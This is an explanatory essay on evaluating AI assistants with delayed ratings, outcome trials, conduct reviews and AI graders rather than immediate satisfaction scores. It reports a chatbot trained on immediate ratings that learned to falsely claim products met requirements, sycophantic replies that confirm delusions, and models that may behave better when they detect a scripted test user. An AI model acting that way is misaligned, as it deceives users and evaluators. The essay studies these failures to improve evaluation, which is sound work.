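Medical practices have also found a way to benefit from good scores without changing their care. Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, examined 301 US practices with at least 100 clinicians each. All had to publish their patient survey scores, but each could choose whether the scores counted toward a separate program that adjusted its pay.

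In the first year, 79% of the practices with the best scores and 66% of those with the worst let their scores count, a gap that could have been due to chance. Two years later, the figures were 96% and 68%. High-scoring practices had apparently learned that letting their scores count helped them. But most low-scoring practices still let theirs count, so not everyone gamed the system.

An average of the scores that counted would make patient experience look better than it was, even if nobody faked a score or treated a patient differently. A developer can create the same problem by running five user surveys and publishing only the three most flattering. The simplest remedy is for the developer to specify in advance which results it will publish, although this doesn't stop anyone from tuning the assistant to those surveys.

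Roberts and colleagues also tested whether requiring practices to publish their scores improved care. They compared patients of practices just large enough to fall under the requirement with patients of somewhat smaller practices, before and after it took effect. Patients' experiences did not improve measurably more at the larger practices. Publishing a score may therefore have little effect, good or bad, if practices lack a strong reason or an easy way to raise it.

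Paying for satisfaction can also encourage good behavior. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives on Physicians’ Effort and Patient Satisfaction* found that doctors who were offered money for satisfying patients got higher scores, protected patients' privacy better and communicated more effectively. The study was small and its conclusions may not apply to other hospitals. But patients can see improvements in privacy and communication and have good reason to want them, so the doctors could raise their scores by treating people better.

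Doctors also have reasons to resist a bad incentive, since they can lose their license for reckless prescribing and most care what happens to their patients. The pain questions determined only part of the 2% of payments at stake. The pressure on a model in training may be much stronger, because reward signals directly shape what it does. Before relying on a satisfaction score, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer used that score, or a close substitute, to train the model, choose the version or pay the team. If so, the evaluator needs at least one measure that the developer did not use for any of these purposes.

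## Asking users again later and measuring what happened to them

The woman who liked a chatbot's advice about her sister may feel differently a month later if the sister still hasn't called. An evaluator can collect delayed ratings, which users give after they have had time to see the consequences, or outcome measures, which record what happened to users afterward, such as whether the sisters are speaking. Both take more work than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and both are hard to interpret without something to compare them with.

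### What a delayed rating can correct

In the simple model, an immediate rating is v + p, the visible benefit plus the pleasantness of the exchange. As time passes, the pleasantness fades and users discover some of the effects that were hidden at first (h). If half of the pleasantness fades and users discover a share k of the hidden effects, then:

Delayed rating = v + p/2 + kh

Here are the ratings of the two invented advice assistants from earlier. System A is pleasant but causes hidden harms, while System B is plainer and causes none.

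| When users rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4 | 3 |
| Later, having discovered none of the harm | 3 | 2.5 |
| Later, having discovered a quarter | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Later, having discovered all of it | 1 | 2.5 |

Asking users again later puts the better assistant ahead only if they have found out enough about what went wrong. The harm that System A does to other people never affects its rating.

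In an experiment in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 participants to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K screen resolution. Participants could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot, which they rated after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then immediately learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again.

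Half of the participants used a chatbot that the researchers had trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that took the outcome into account.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
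| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. Judged by the immediate ratings alone, the two chatbots would have seemed equal.

### Training on simulated hindsight

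A developer can't wait months for each of the thousands of ratings it needs to train a model, so Liang and colleagues simulated the delayed ratings. A language model played the customer and decided what to buy after talking to the chatbot. It then worked out the result, for example that the product lacked 8K resolution, and judged the chatbot with that knowledge.

An immediate rating depends partly on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and a chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. The simulated result depends on the product itself, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this is true even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

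In their simulations, when they trained a model on immediate ratings, satisfaction kept rising while the value of customers' decisions fell below zero. The model learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't. When they trained with simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction and value both rose.

Shopping advice is easy to judge because evaluators can check it against a list of product features, but they have no such list for a quarrel between sisters. A language model simulating how the quarrel turned out might make the same mistakes as the chatbot that flattered the woman, so its errors would no longer be independent of the advice. Liang and colleagues also say that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

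### Claude users who seemed to act on its advice

Real users don't always discover that advice has harmed them. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users, which it defines as leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself.

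They first used a small model to set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. Anthropic, which published a summary of the research, gives these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
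| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral verdicts | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rating that is one level off can still label a moderate case as severe.

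The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got above-average ratings, whichever kind of risk they involved. The researchers then looked for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user reporting that they had sent a message Claude wrote and now regretted it. Approval was well below average when these signs concerned actions or value judgments, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

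The low approval is weaker evidence for delayed ratings than it appears, because the method partly guaranteed it. The researchers often identified a distorted action by the user's expressed regret, and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. Someone who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result would not have counted. We therefore can't use these data to estimate how often people who act on Claude's advice come to regret it.

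Delayed ratings have a serious limit, which is that the users with false beliefs may still hold them when asked again. Some came to believe in conspiracies and told Claude "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships or lost money, yet most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In the model's terms, k is zero for these users, and they might give another enthusiastic rating six months later. Delayed ratings work best when later events show users that the assistant was wrong, as when an office rejects a visa application that the assistant had called complete.

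### When to ask and what to ask

An evaluator should follow up with users after the main consequences have appeared but before users forget what the assistant told them. That might mean waiting a day for a recipe, a few weeks for a quarrel and six months for a lease. When the right time is unclear, it is safer to follow up twice.

User ratings can change in as little as two weeks. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared people who set goals with a chatbot, people who used a questionnaire and a control group. The chatbot's average recommendation score was 0.86 standard deviations above the control group's at first, but only 0.32 above it two weeks later. Both analyses covered 323 people, so dropout probably doesn't explain the change. The immediate rating exaggerated the chatbot's advantage but was right to favor it, since the chatbot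 did help people make progress.

The survey should first ask whether the user followed the advice and what happened next. It can then ask whether they regret following it and whether they would follow the same advice again. Someone who took a job on sound advice may regret it because the company went bankrupt a month later, but still say they would follow the advice again. Asking "Knowing only what you knew then, would you follow this advice again?" helps users judge the advice separately from its outcome.

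Using a chatbot can also change the views of the person rating it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew personal details about them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that chatbot use shifted people's preferences toward emotional support from AI even when they had not chosen it. If the woman rates the chatbot higher after a month, she may simply have got used to it. An evaluator can allow for this by randomly assigning users to two versions and asking both groups the same questions at the same time.

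### When people do not answer the second survey

Many people who answer a survey will ignore a follow-up a month later. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but if people who were badly advised stop responding in one group but not the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

A simple check is whether the missing answers could reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two versions. Among those who answer the later survey, 30% of version A's users regret following its advice, compared with 20% of version B's. The least favorable assumption for B is that, among the users who didn't answer, none of A's regret following the advice and all of B's do.

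| Share who answer | Regret for A if no missing user regrets it | Regret for B if every missing user does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 36% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 24% |

If only 80% of users answer, B could turn out to be the worse version once the missing users are counted, but if 95% answer, B remains better even in this extreme case. Real dropouts are rarely so one-sided, and an evaluator can also test milder assumptions. Still, paying people to answer and sending reminders may strengthen the evidence more than recruiting more users at the start.

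Comparing dropout between groups also helps. A trial of chatbots for medical decisions lost 101 people after assigning them to four groups. Each group lost between 20 and 30, which is about the variation chance would produce. Similar numbers don't prove that the same kinds of people left, so the evaluator should also compare what the dropouts in each group said about themselves at the beginning.

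### Asking how people are instead of how they liked it

Medical researchers distinguish between patient-reported experiences and patient-reported outcomes. Experiences concern the care, such as whether the nurses explained things clearly, while outcomes concern the patient's own condition, such as how much pain they have or whether they can climb stairs. A patient can truthfully report that the nurses were excellent and that their knee still hurts.

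An evaluator of an AI assistant can ask users an experience question, such as "Was the advice helpful?", or an outcome question, such as "How often have you felt down in the past two weeks?" With an outcome question, users report how they are and the evaluator estimates the assistant's effect by comparing groups, so users don't have to work out what the assistant did for them.

Generous people may still give cheerful answers to both questions, which is another reason to assign people to versions at random.

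Before seeing any results, the evaluator should choose the main outcome and say which direction counts as better. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which the assistant affects, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Publicly registering the choice also guards against the selective reporting described earlier.

A comparison group matters just as much. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of a mental health chatbot for four weeks but had no comparison group. Those users began with below-average life satisfaction, and people who seek help at a low point often improve anyway. The lack of a comparison group can also hide a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomized trial with college students, tested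 whether a chatbot could raise students' well-being as well as limit any decline in it. If students using the chatbot got slightly worse while a control group got much worse, the chatbot would have helped them, but without the control group it would look harmful.

### Personal advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants took part again two to three weeks later.

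By the follow-up, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. But their well-being was no better than the control group's. It was slightly lower right after the conversation, and at follow-up the difference was −0.02 on the study's combined scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any benefit was probably very small.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked people later whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The control group showed the same gap, although its members had only talked about their hobbies. Overall, the groups' delayed ratings were about equal, and so was their well-being, so the ratings were accurate as a comparison between groups. A developer that surveyed only its own users might have mistaken the gap between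 those who followed the advice and those who didn't for proof that the advice worked.

The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better than not using one. A general measure of well-being may also miss practical benefits, such as a better-written job application.

An average can hide people who got much worse, so the researchers also counted those people, using two short questionnaires that doctors use to screen for depression and anxiety. About 6% to 8% of people moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem or got clearly worse, and the rates were similar in every group. This is only weak reassurance about rare harm. If participants were divided evenly among the trial's nine groups, the control group had about 256 people, and the trial could reliably have detected only an increase of at least about five percentage points.

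### Loneliness after a month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

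On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether the chatbot caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

Favorable opinions of the chatbot were associated with both good and bad outcomes. People who trusted it more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, and people who saw it as a friend socialized less. But people who thought it showed concern for their feelings socialized more. These are comparisons between users with different opinions, so they have the same weakness as the studies of satisfied patients. For example, becoming dependent on the chatbot may have led people to trust it more.

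An evaluator can misread the comparison between voice and text even though people were randomly assigned. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the engaging voice seems to have made people use the chatbot more, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Adjusting for time could therefore hide some of the harm the voice did. An evaluator should first compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, and adjust only for facts from before the trial began.

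### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

Some outcomes can be measured without a long wait, because experts can settle the right answer beforehand. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

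| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, and about equally well at choosing the next step. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions. The other two models had no significant effect on recommendations. Most of the control group had not used a language model for the task, so the two groups weren't rating the same experience. Still, you could not tell from the GPT-4o users' recommendations that they had done worse than people with a search engine.

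The main problem was how participants and the models communicated, rather than the models' medical knowledge. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants also failed to pick out the best of the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and current ones have much more medical knowledge. Newer models might also ask better questions, but only a test with people can show whether that helps.

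Bean and colleagues also ran the study with simulated participants. These named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios. This is a reason to be careful with simulated hindsight. Simulated users may be good enough for training a model, but evaluators still need real people to find out whether the training worked.

### Hospital records and other recent trials

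Where records show what happened to users, evaluators can use them instead of surveys. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, where a randomly chosen group of patients got access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned against drugs and encouraged tests. Access lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

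Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the offer had no effect on anyone else, the effect on users was much larger:

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

Patients with access were less satisfied with their visits, although the survey was small and its estimates imprecise. A hospital that judged the chatbot by satisfaction might have dropped it. The records are more favorable to the chatbot, since the hospital was probably prescribing some drugs too freely and patients with access did not return more often within two weeks. But Chen and colleagues don't conclude that the patients were better off. Some may have missed drugs they needed, and some of the tests may have been useless. Measuring what happened to people helps an evaluator only if the evaluator can tell whether it was good for them.

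The trial also looked for effects on patients who had no access to the chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which doctors would see chatbot users, then compared those doctors' other patients with the patients of doctors who saw none. They found no difference. An evaluator could use the same design for the earlier example of an assistant that polishes job applications, by offering it in some towns and not in others.

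Even a large trial can survey users too early. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment, and offered the study to 5,960 adults through Google's health app. Its users were more likely than users of an ordinary chatbot to say they felt prepared and satisfied. But they answered right after the conversation, before they could find out at the appointment whether they were prepared.

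Ratings and outcomes sometimes agree. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained reduction in distress among people who talked to a chatbot about a breakup, and they gave it 7.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. A control group that only filled in surveys gave their experience 5.8. A developer could reasonably take this as evidence for the chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence that ratings could help them choose between two chatbots, because people might prefer nearly any sympathetic conversation to a questionnaire.

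### Cost, delay and outcomes that take years

The cost of a trial depends heavily on its design. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for five sessions averaging 26 minutes each, plus a $4 bonus. That comes to about $47 per person, or $47,000 for the 992 participants, not counting staff and the initial survey. Either sum is small for a company that trains large models, but could be too much for an outside evaluator with many versions to test.

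The delay before results come out is often a bigger problem. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results in November 2025, by which time many users had moved on to newer models. A trial's results are more likely to stay useful if developers test a type of behavior, such as whether an assistant challenges users or agrees with them, rather than a particular model version. Even then, the results may not carry over exactly to the next model.

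Some outcomes take decades. An evaluator can't wait until someone retires to find out whether an assistant gave good pension advice, but can check after three months whether the person is saving more and paying lower fees. These early signs are proxies, measured in place of what matters, and can mislead in the same way as a satisfaction score. For example, someone might save more by borrowing on a credit card. The evaluator should choose an early sign that other research has linked to the final outcome, and check for obvious ways to improve that sign without helping the person.

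A developer can also keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a year. This reveals slow effects that a three-week trial would miss, but those users go without any real improvement during that time. The developer should end the comparison early if one version proves clearly harmful.

### Privacy and the ethics of follow-up

Following up with users requires linking each person to a conversation, which may be about an illness, an affair or a crime. The safest approach is to ask for consent at the start, store the version of the assistant and the survey answers, and delete the conversation unless the user agrees to share it. But an evaluator who finds that a version harmed people may then lack the transcripts needed to work out why. Requiring consent also narrows the sample, since people with more to hide are probably less likely to agree.

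A follow-up message can harm the user. A notification that reads "Did you leave your husband?" could put someone in danger if he sees it first. Evaluators should just notify users that a survey is ready and show the details only after they sign in.

Researchers must also protect people during the trial. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution and explained where to find mental health support. They also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Filtering was the right choice, but it means the trial tested a safer chatbot than the one the public was using. Akbulut and colleagues found in a small pilot study that their chatbot was making conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before the main study. Afterward,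 they explained the experiment to participants and let them ask for their data to be deleted.

No evaluator should randomly assign people to advice that is probably dangerous just to measure the harm. Invented cases, like the ones Bean and colleagues used, are better for that purpose.

Consent is hardest to obtain from people outside the conversation. A developer can ask the woman whether her sister has called, but asking the sister how the chatbot's advice affected her would reveal that the woman had discussed her with a chatbot.

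## Judging the system's conduct without relying on the user

An evaluator can't easily ask the sister what the chatbot's advice did to her, but can ask someone else to read the conversation and say whether the chatbot treated her fairly. This is a conduct review, in which people other than the user judge a system's behavior against stated criteria. It takes days instead of months, and it can catch a harmful reply that the user loved. Reviewers make mistakes too, so the evaluator has to design the review to measure how reliable they are.

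### Carrying out a conduct review

The evaluator should write the criteria before anyone looks at the ratings. "The reply is ethical" is too vague, because two reviewers will read it differently. For an assistant that advises on family quarrels, better criteria would be "The reply considers how the other person might see it" and "The reply treats the user's suspicion as a fact." Some criteria should penalize excessive caution, because otherwise an assistant that is too cautious to help anyone will get perfect marks. Trying the criteria on 20 or 30 conversations usually reveals which ones need rewriting.

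The next step is to draw two samples of conversations. A random sample shows how often the assistant behaves badly, and a sample of high-risk conversations, such as those about medication or violence, helps find rare failures. The evaluator must weight the results by each group's share of all conversations rather than pool them. Suppose 5% of conversations are high-risk. Reviewers read 300 of these and find 30 failures (10%), then read 300 of the others and find 3 (1%). The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%. Pooling the samples would give 33 failures in 600, or 5.5%, which is almost four times too high. Finding no failures in a random sample of 300 wouldn't prove there are none, since the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

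Reviewers should not see the users' ratings, because knowing that a user was delighted makes it harder to call the reply bad. They also shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote the reply. At least two people should judge each conversation separately before discussing it.

Finally, the evaluator reports how well the reviewers agreed. Suppose two reviewers each fail 10 of 100 replies, but only five of these are the same replies. They agree on 90 replies out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each failed 10 replies at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

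kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement of 0.90 for the 0.82 expected by chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This describes two people who agree on only half of the failures each of them found much better than the raw figure does.

### Experts with written criteria

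Experts are most useful for judging credence goods, such as medical and legal advice, because they can see faults that users can't. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, which contains 5,000 conversations about health and criteria that physicians wrote for each one. A reply to someone with a sudden, severe headache might gain points for telling them to get emergency care and lose points for suggesting a painkiller and rest. A language model checks each reply against the criteria, because having physicians check them all would be slow and expensive.

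The choice of grading model affects the scores. In *MeditronFO* (2026), researchers scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a different grader from the one OpenAI used. They let the model reason less than OpenAI had, yet it scored higher on the full test and on its 1,000 hardest conversations. They attribute this to the grader. The gap also varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction would remove it. The researchers therefore compare models only when the same grader has scored them all. Setup errors can also affect scores. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, after 19 days because the test had been misconfigured.

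Experts also judge the text of a reply, not what a real person does with it. In Bean and colleagues' trial of medical decisions, the models did much better alone than people did with the models' help. A panel of doctors reading the models' own answers would have missed most of that problem.

### Scripted users and actors posing as patients

Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients, and researchers also send them to clinics unannounced. The actor describes the same symptoms to every doctor, and the researchers know in advance what a good doctor should ask and do. Differences in how the doctors act therefore can't come from differences between their patients. The method works well for testing whether doctors refuse unnecessary antibiotics, since the actor has nothing that an antibiotic would treat. But it can't show whether patients recover, because the actor was never ill.

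An evaluator can test an assistant in the same way, usually with a language model in place of the actor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the procedure. Policy experts write a description of a user's personality, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user over a long conversation. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

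Scripted conversations let evaluators test situations that are rare or too dangerous to wait for, without reading anyone's private messages. One of Anthropic's tests uses 16 scenarios about covert political influence, in which the user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. The model wrote legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule or the fictional account histories that would have made fake accounts look like independent voices. Each scenario produces ten conversations, but these resemble each other, so the 160 conversations provide less information than 160 separate scenarios would.

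A scripted user behaves as its author expects, which real users often don't. In Bean's study, the simulated participants did much better than the real ones. The tested model may also detect that the user isn't real and behave better than usual. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem in a related test by starting some scenarios from real sessions inside the company.

### AI graders checked against people

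An AI grader can read every conversation in a large sample, while human reviewers might manage a few hundred. Before relying on an AI grader, an evaluator should have people judge some of the same conversations without seeing its verdicts.

*MeditronFO* includes a check of this kind, using 29,511 judgments, each made by two to five physicians, about whether a reply met a HealthBench criterion. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gets at most about 0.5. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against each other.

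A model that agrees with physicians more often than they agree with one another may be the more reliable judge. Suppose there is a correct answer, each physician finds it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two physicians will then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that is right 90% of the time will agree with a physician 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). But if most physicians overlook the same fault, a model that also overlooks it will look just as good.

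Overall agreement is also a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. If 2% of conversations are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. The evaluator needs to measure both the share of bad conversations the grader catches and the share of good ones it wrongly fails.

Suppose it catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. In 1,000 conversations, 20 of them bad, it will flag 16 bad ones and 49 good ones, so three quarters of its flags are false alarms. The evaluator can still recover the true failure rate:

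True rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share caught − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The correction works for comparing two versions only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with both. If one version gives bad advice in a friendlier tone, the grader may catch less of it, so people should check a sample from each version.

### People standing in for those affected

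A general reviewer might approve the landlord's advertisement that left out the damp, because it is well written and contains no false statements. Someone who has rented a damp flat would be more likely to notice the omission. The evaluator can recruit such people to read the conversation from the absent person's position and answer a specific question, such as "Did the advertisement leave out anything you would need to know?"

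To find out how much approval depends on the reader's position, the evaluator could randomly assign half of the reviewers to imagine being the landlord and half the tenant. If 90% of the "landlords" approve of the reply but only 40% of the "tenants" do, a score collected from landlords leaves out objections that tenants would have.

Reviewers who stand in for an absent person can be too harsh on the assistant. A tenant may dislike paying the market rent, and a job applicant may dislike losing to someone with a better letter, but neither has been wronged. Reviewers should therefore judge whether the assistant treated the absent person unfairly, not whether that person would have preferred another result. Reviewers also have only the user's account of events. The woman, for example, may not have told the chatbot that she had insulted her sister at the last three dinners as well.

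A test of political fairness could be adapted to avoid this last problem. Anthropic gives its models 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposite political positions and checks whether both get equally thorough treatment. An evaluator could write similar pairs about quarrels, with the woman describing the dinner in one prompt and her sister describing it in the other. If the assistant tells each of them she was entirely right, the evaluator knows it is flattering at least one of them, without having to decide who was at fault.

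### Comparing a chatbot's influence with public deliberation

Reviewers find it especially hard to judge political persuasion fairly. If a chatbot talks someone into supporting higher taxes, a reviewer who opposes them may see manipulation where another sees good information. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a chatbot's influence with the effect of people discussing the subject properly among themselves, which avoids asking which opinion is correct.

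Their standard is the deliberative poll. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey them again. The change in average opinion suggests what the public would think if it had time to consider the question.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and the rules for chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a set of proposals with the chatbot, and the rest discussed travel. Everyone gave their opinions before and after the conversation.

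| | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of average changes | Used as the standard | Tended to match the polls |
| Spread of opinions (0 to 10 scale) | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by about 0.1 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Fell by 0.31 | No clear change (+0.03) |

The match in direction was statistically significant for both the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and the other political questions (p = 0.02). People who had discussed travel showed no clear match, but that group was only a third as large, so the test was less sensitive. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' influence was broadly desirable.

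Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may agree with its user more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they did not test this. The increase in spread is also uncertain, because it was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

Participants' ratings would not have helped anyone choose between the chatbots. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. Yet the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's opinions. The study may have been too small to detect modest differences, since it divided participants among 12 topics as well as six models.

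A chatbot could match the polls by inventing statistics that move opinion in the same direction, so someone still has to read the conversations to judge whether it persuaded people fairly. A chatbot might also be right to differ from a poll based on outdated facts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the two kinds of influence may work differently, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They also point out that experts chose the briefing materials, that all the data are American and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy.

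### Well-being tests in current system cards

Developers now publish some conduct tests in their system cards. Anthropic reports these results for Claude Fable 5.1 in conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| | Model without standing instructions | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to a single risky message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Long conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

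The first column describes what another company gets if it builds a product on the model and adds no instructions. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model follows instructions that Anthropic wrote. An evaluator should therefore test the product that people use.

Models scored much better on single messages than in long conversations, partly because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If 95% of a model's replies were acceptable, it would get through ten in a row without a fault only 60% of the time. The margins of error are too wide to rank the recent Claude models, which scored between 54% and 69% without instructions.

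Reading the conversations revealed a fault in replies that users in distress might well have rated highly. The model's replies sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, though the same replies discouraged self-harm and pointed to human help. Before the launch, Anthropic added an instruction on claude.ai that partly corrected this.

Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* treats sycophancy as a well-being issue too. The company's main test for it is an automated audit. One AI model sets up situations and plays the users, drawing on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Another scores the tested model on several dozen qualities, including excessive praise or agreement, encouragement of delusions, support for the user's independence, and whether the model's actions are good for the user.

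In the audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than earlier models, but it did worse than Claude Opus 5 on being good for the user and supporting independence. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the scenarios. Most of the tests are in English, and the company says they cover very long conversations less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results similar to those of Opus 5. The company has upgraded Fable since these tests, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

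OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests of emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. A language model checks whether replies break the company's policies, including its policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI worked with clinicians on the changes to ChatGPT itself, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers emotional reliance in its tests for users under 18. The tests check, for example, whether the model keeps to OpenAI's limits for teenagers, who should not come to treat it as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories tested.

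OpenAI warns that the failure rates in these tests are not typical of ordinary use, because it chose difficult cases. For its main safety tests, it chose cases that existing models handled badly. This can make a new model look better than it is. If an old model failed some of those cases by chance, a new model that was no better would probably still score higher on them. Adding cases chosen without regard to any model's performance would make the comparison fairer.

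These tests examine what the model writes, so they can't show whether real users become dependent on it. Researchers have to follow people over time to learn that, as in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

### Objections to outside judgment

Experts disagree, as the HealthBench physicians did. Some disagreement comes from ordinary error, which using several reviewers can reduce. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be right 94% of the time. An evaluator can also report clear failures separately from disputed cases. But extra reviewers don't help when they all learned the same mistaken rule, or when thoughtful people disagree, as they might about whether to put a parent in a care home. On such questions, reviewers can check whether the assistant presented the choice honestly, but they shouldn't mark it down for an answer that a majority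 disliked.

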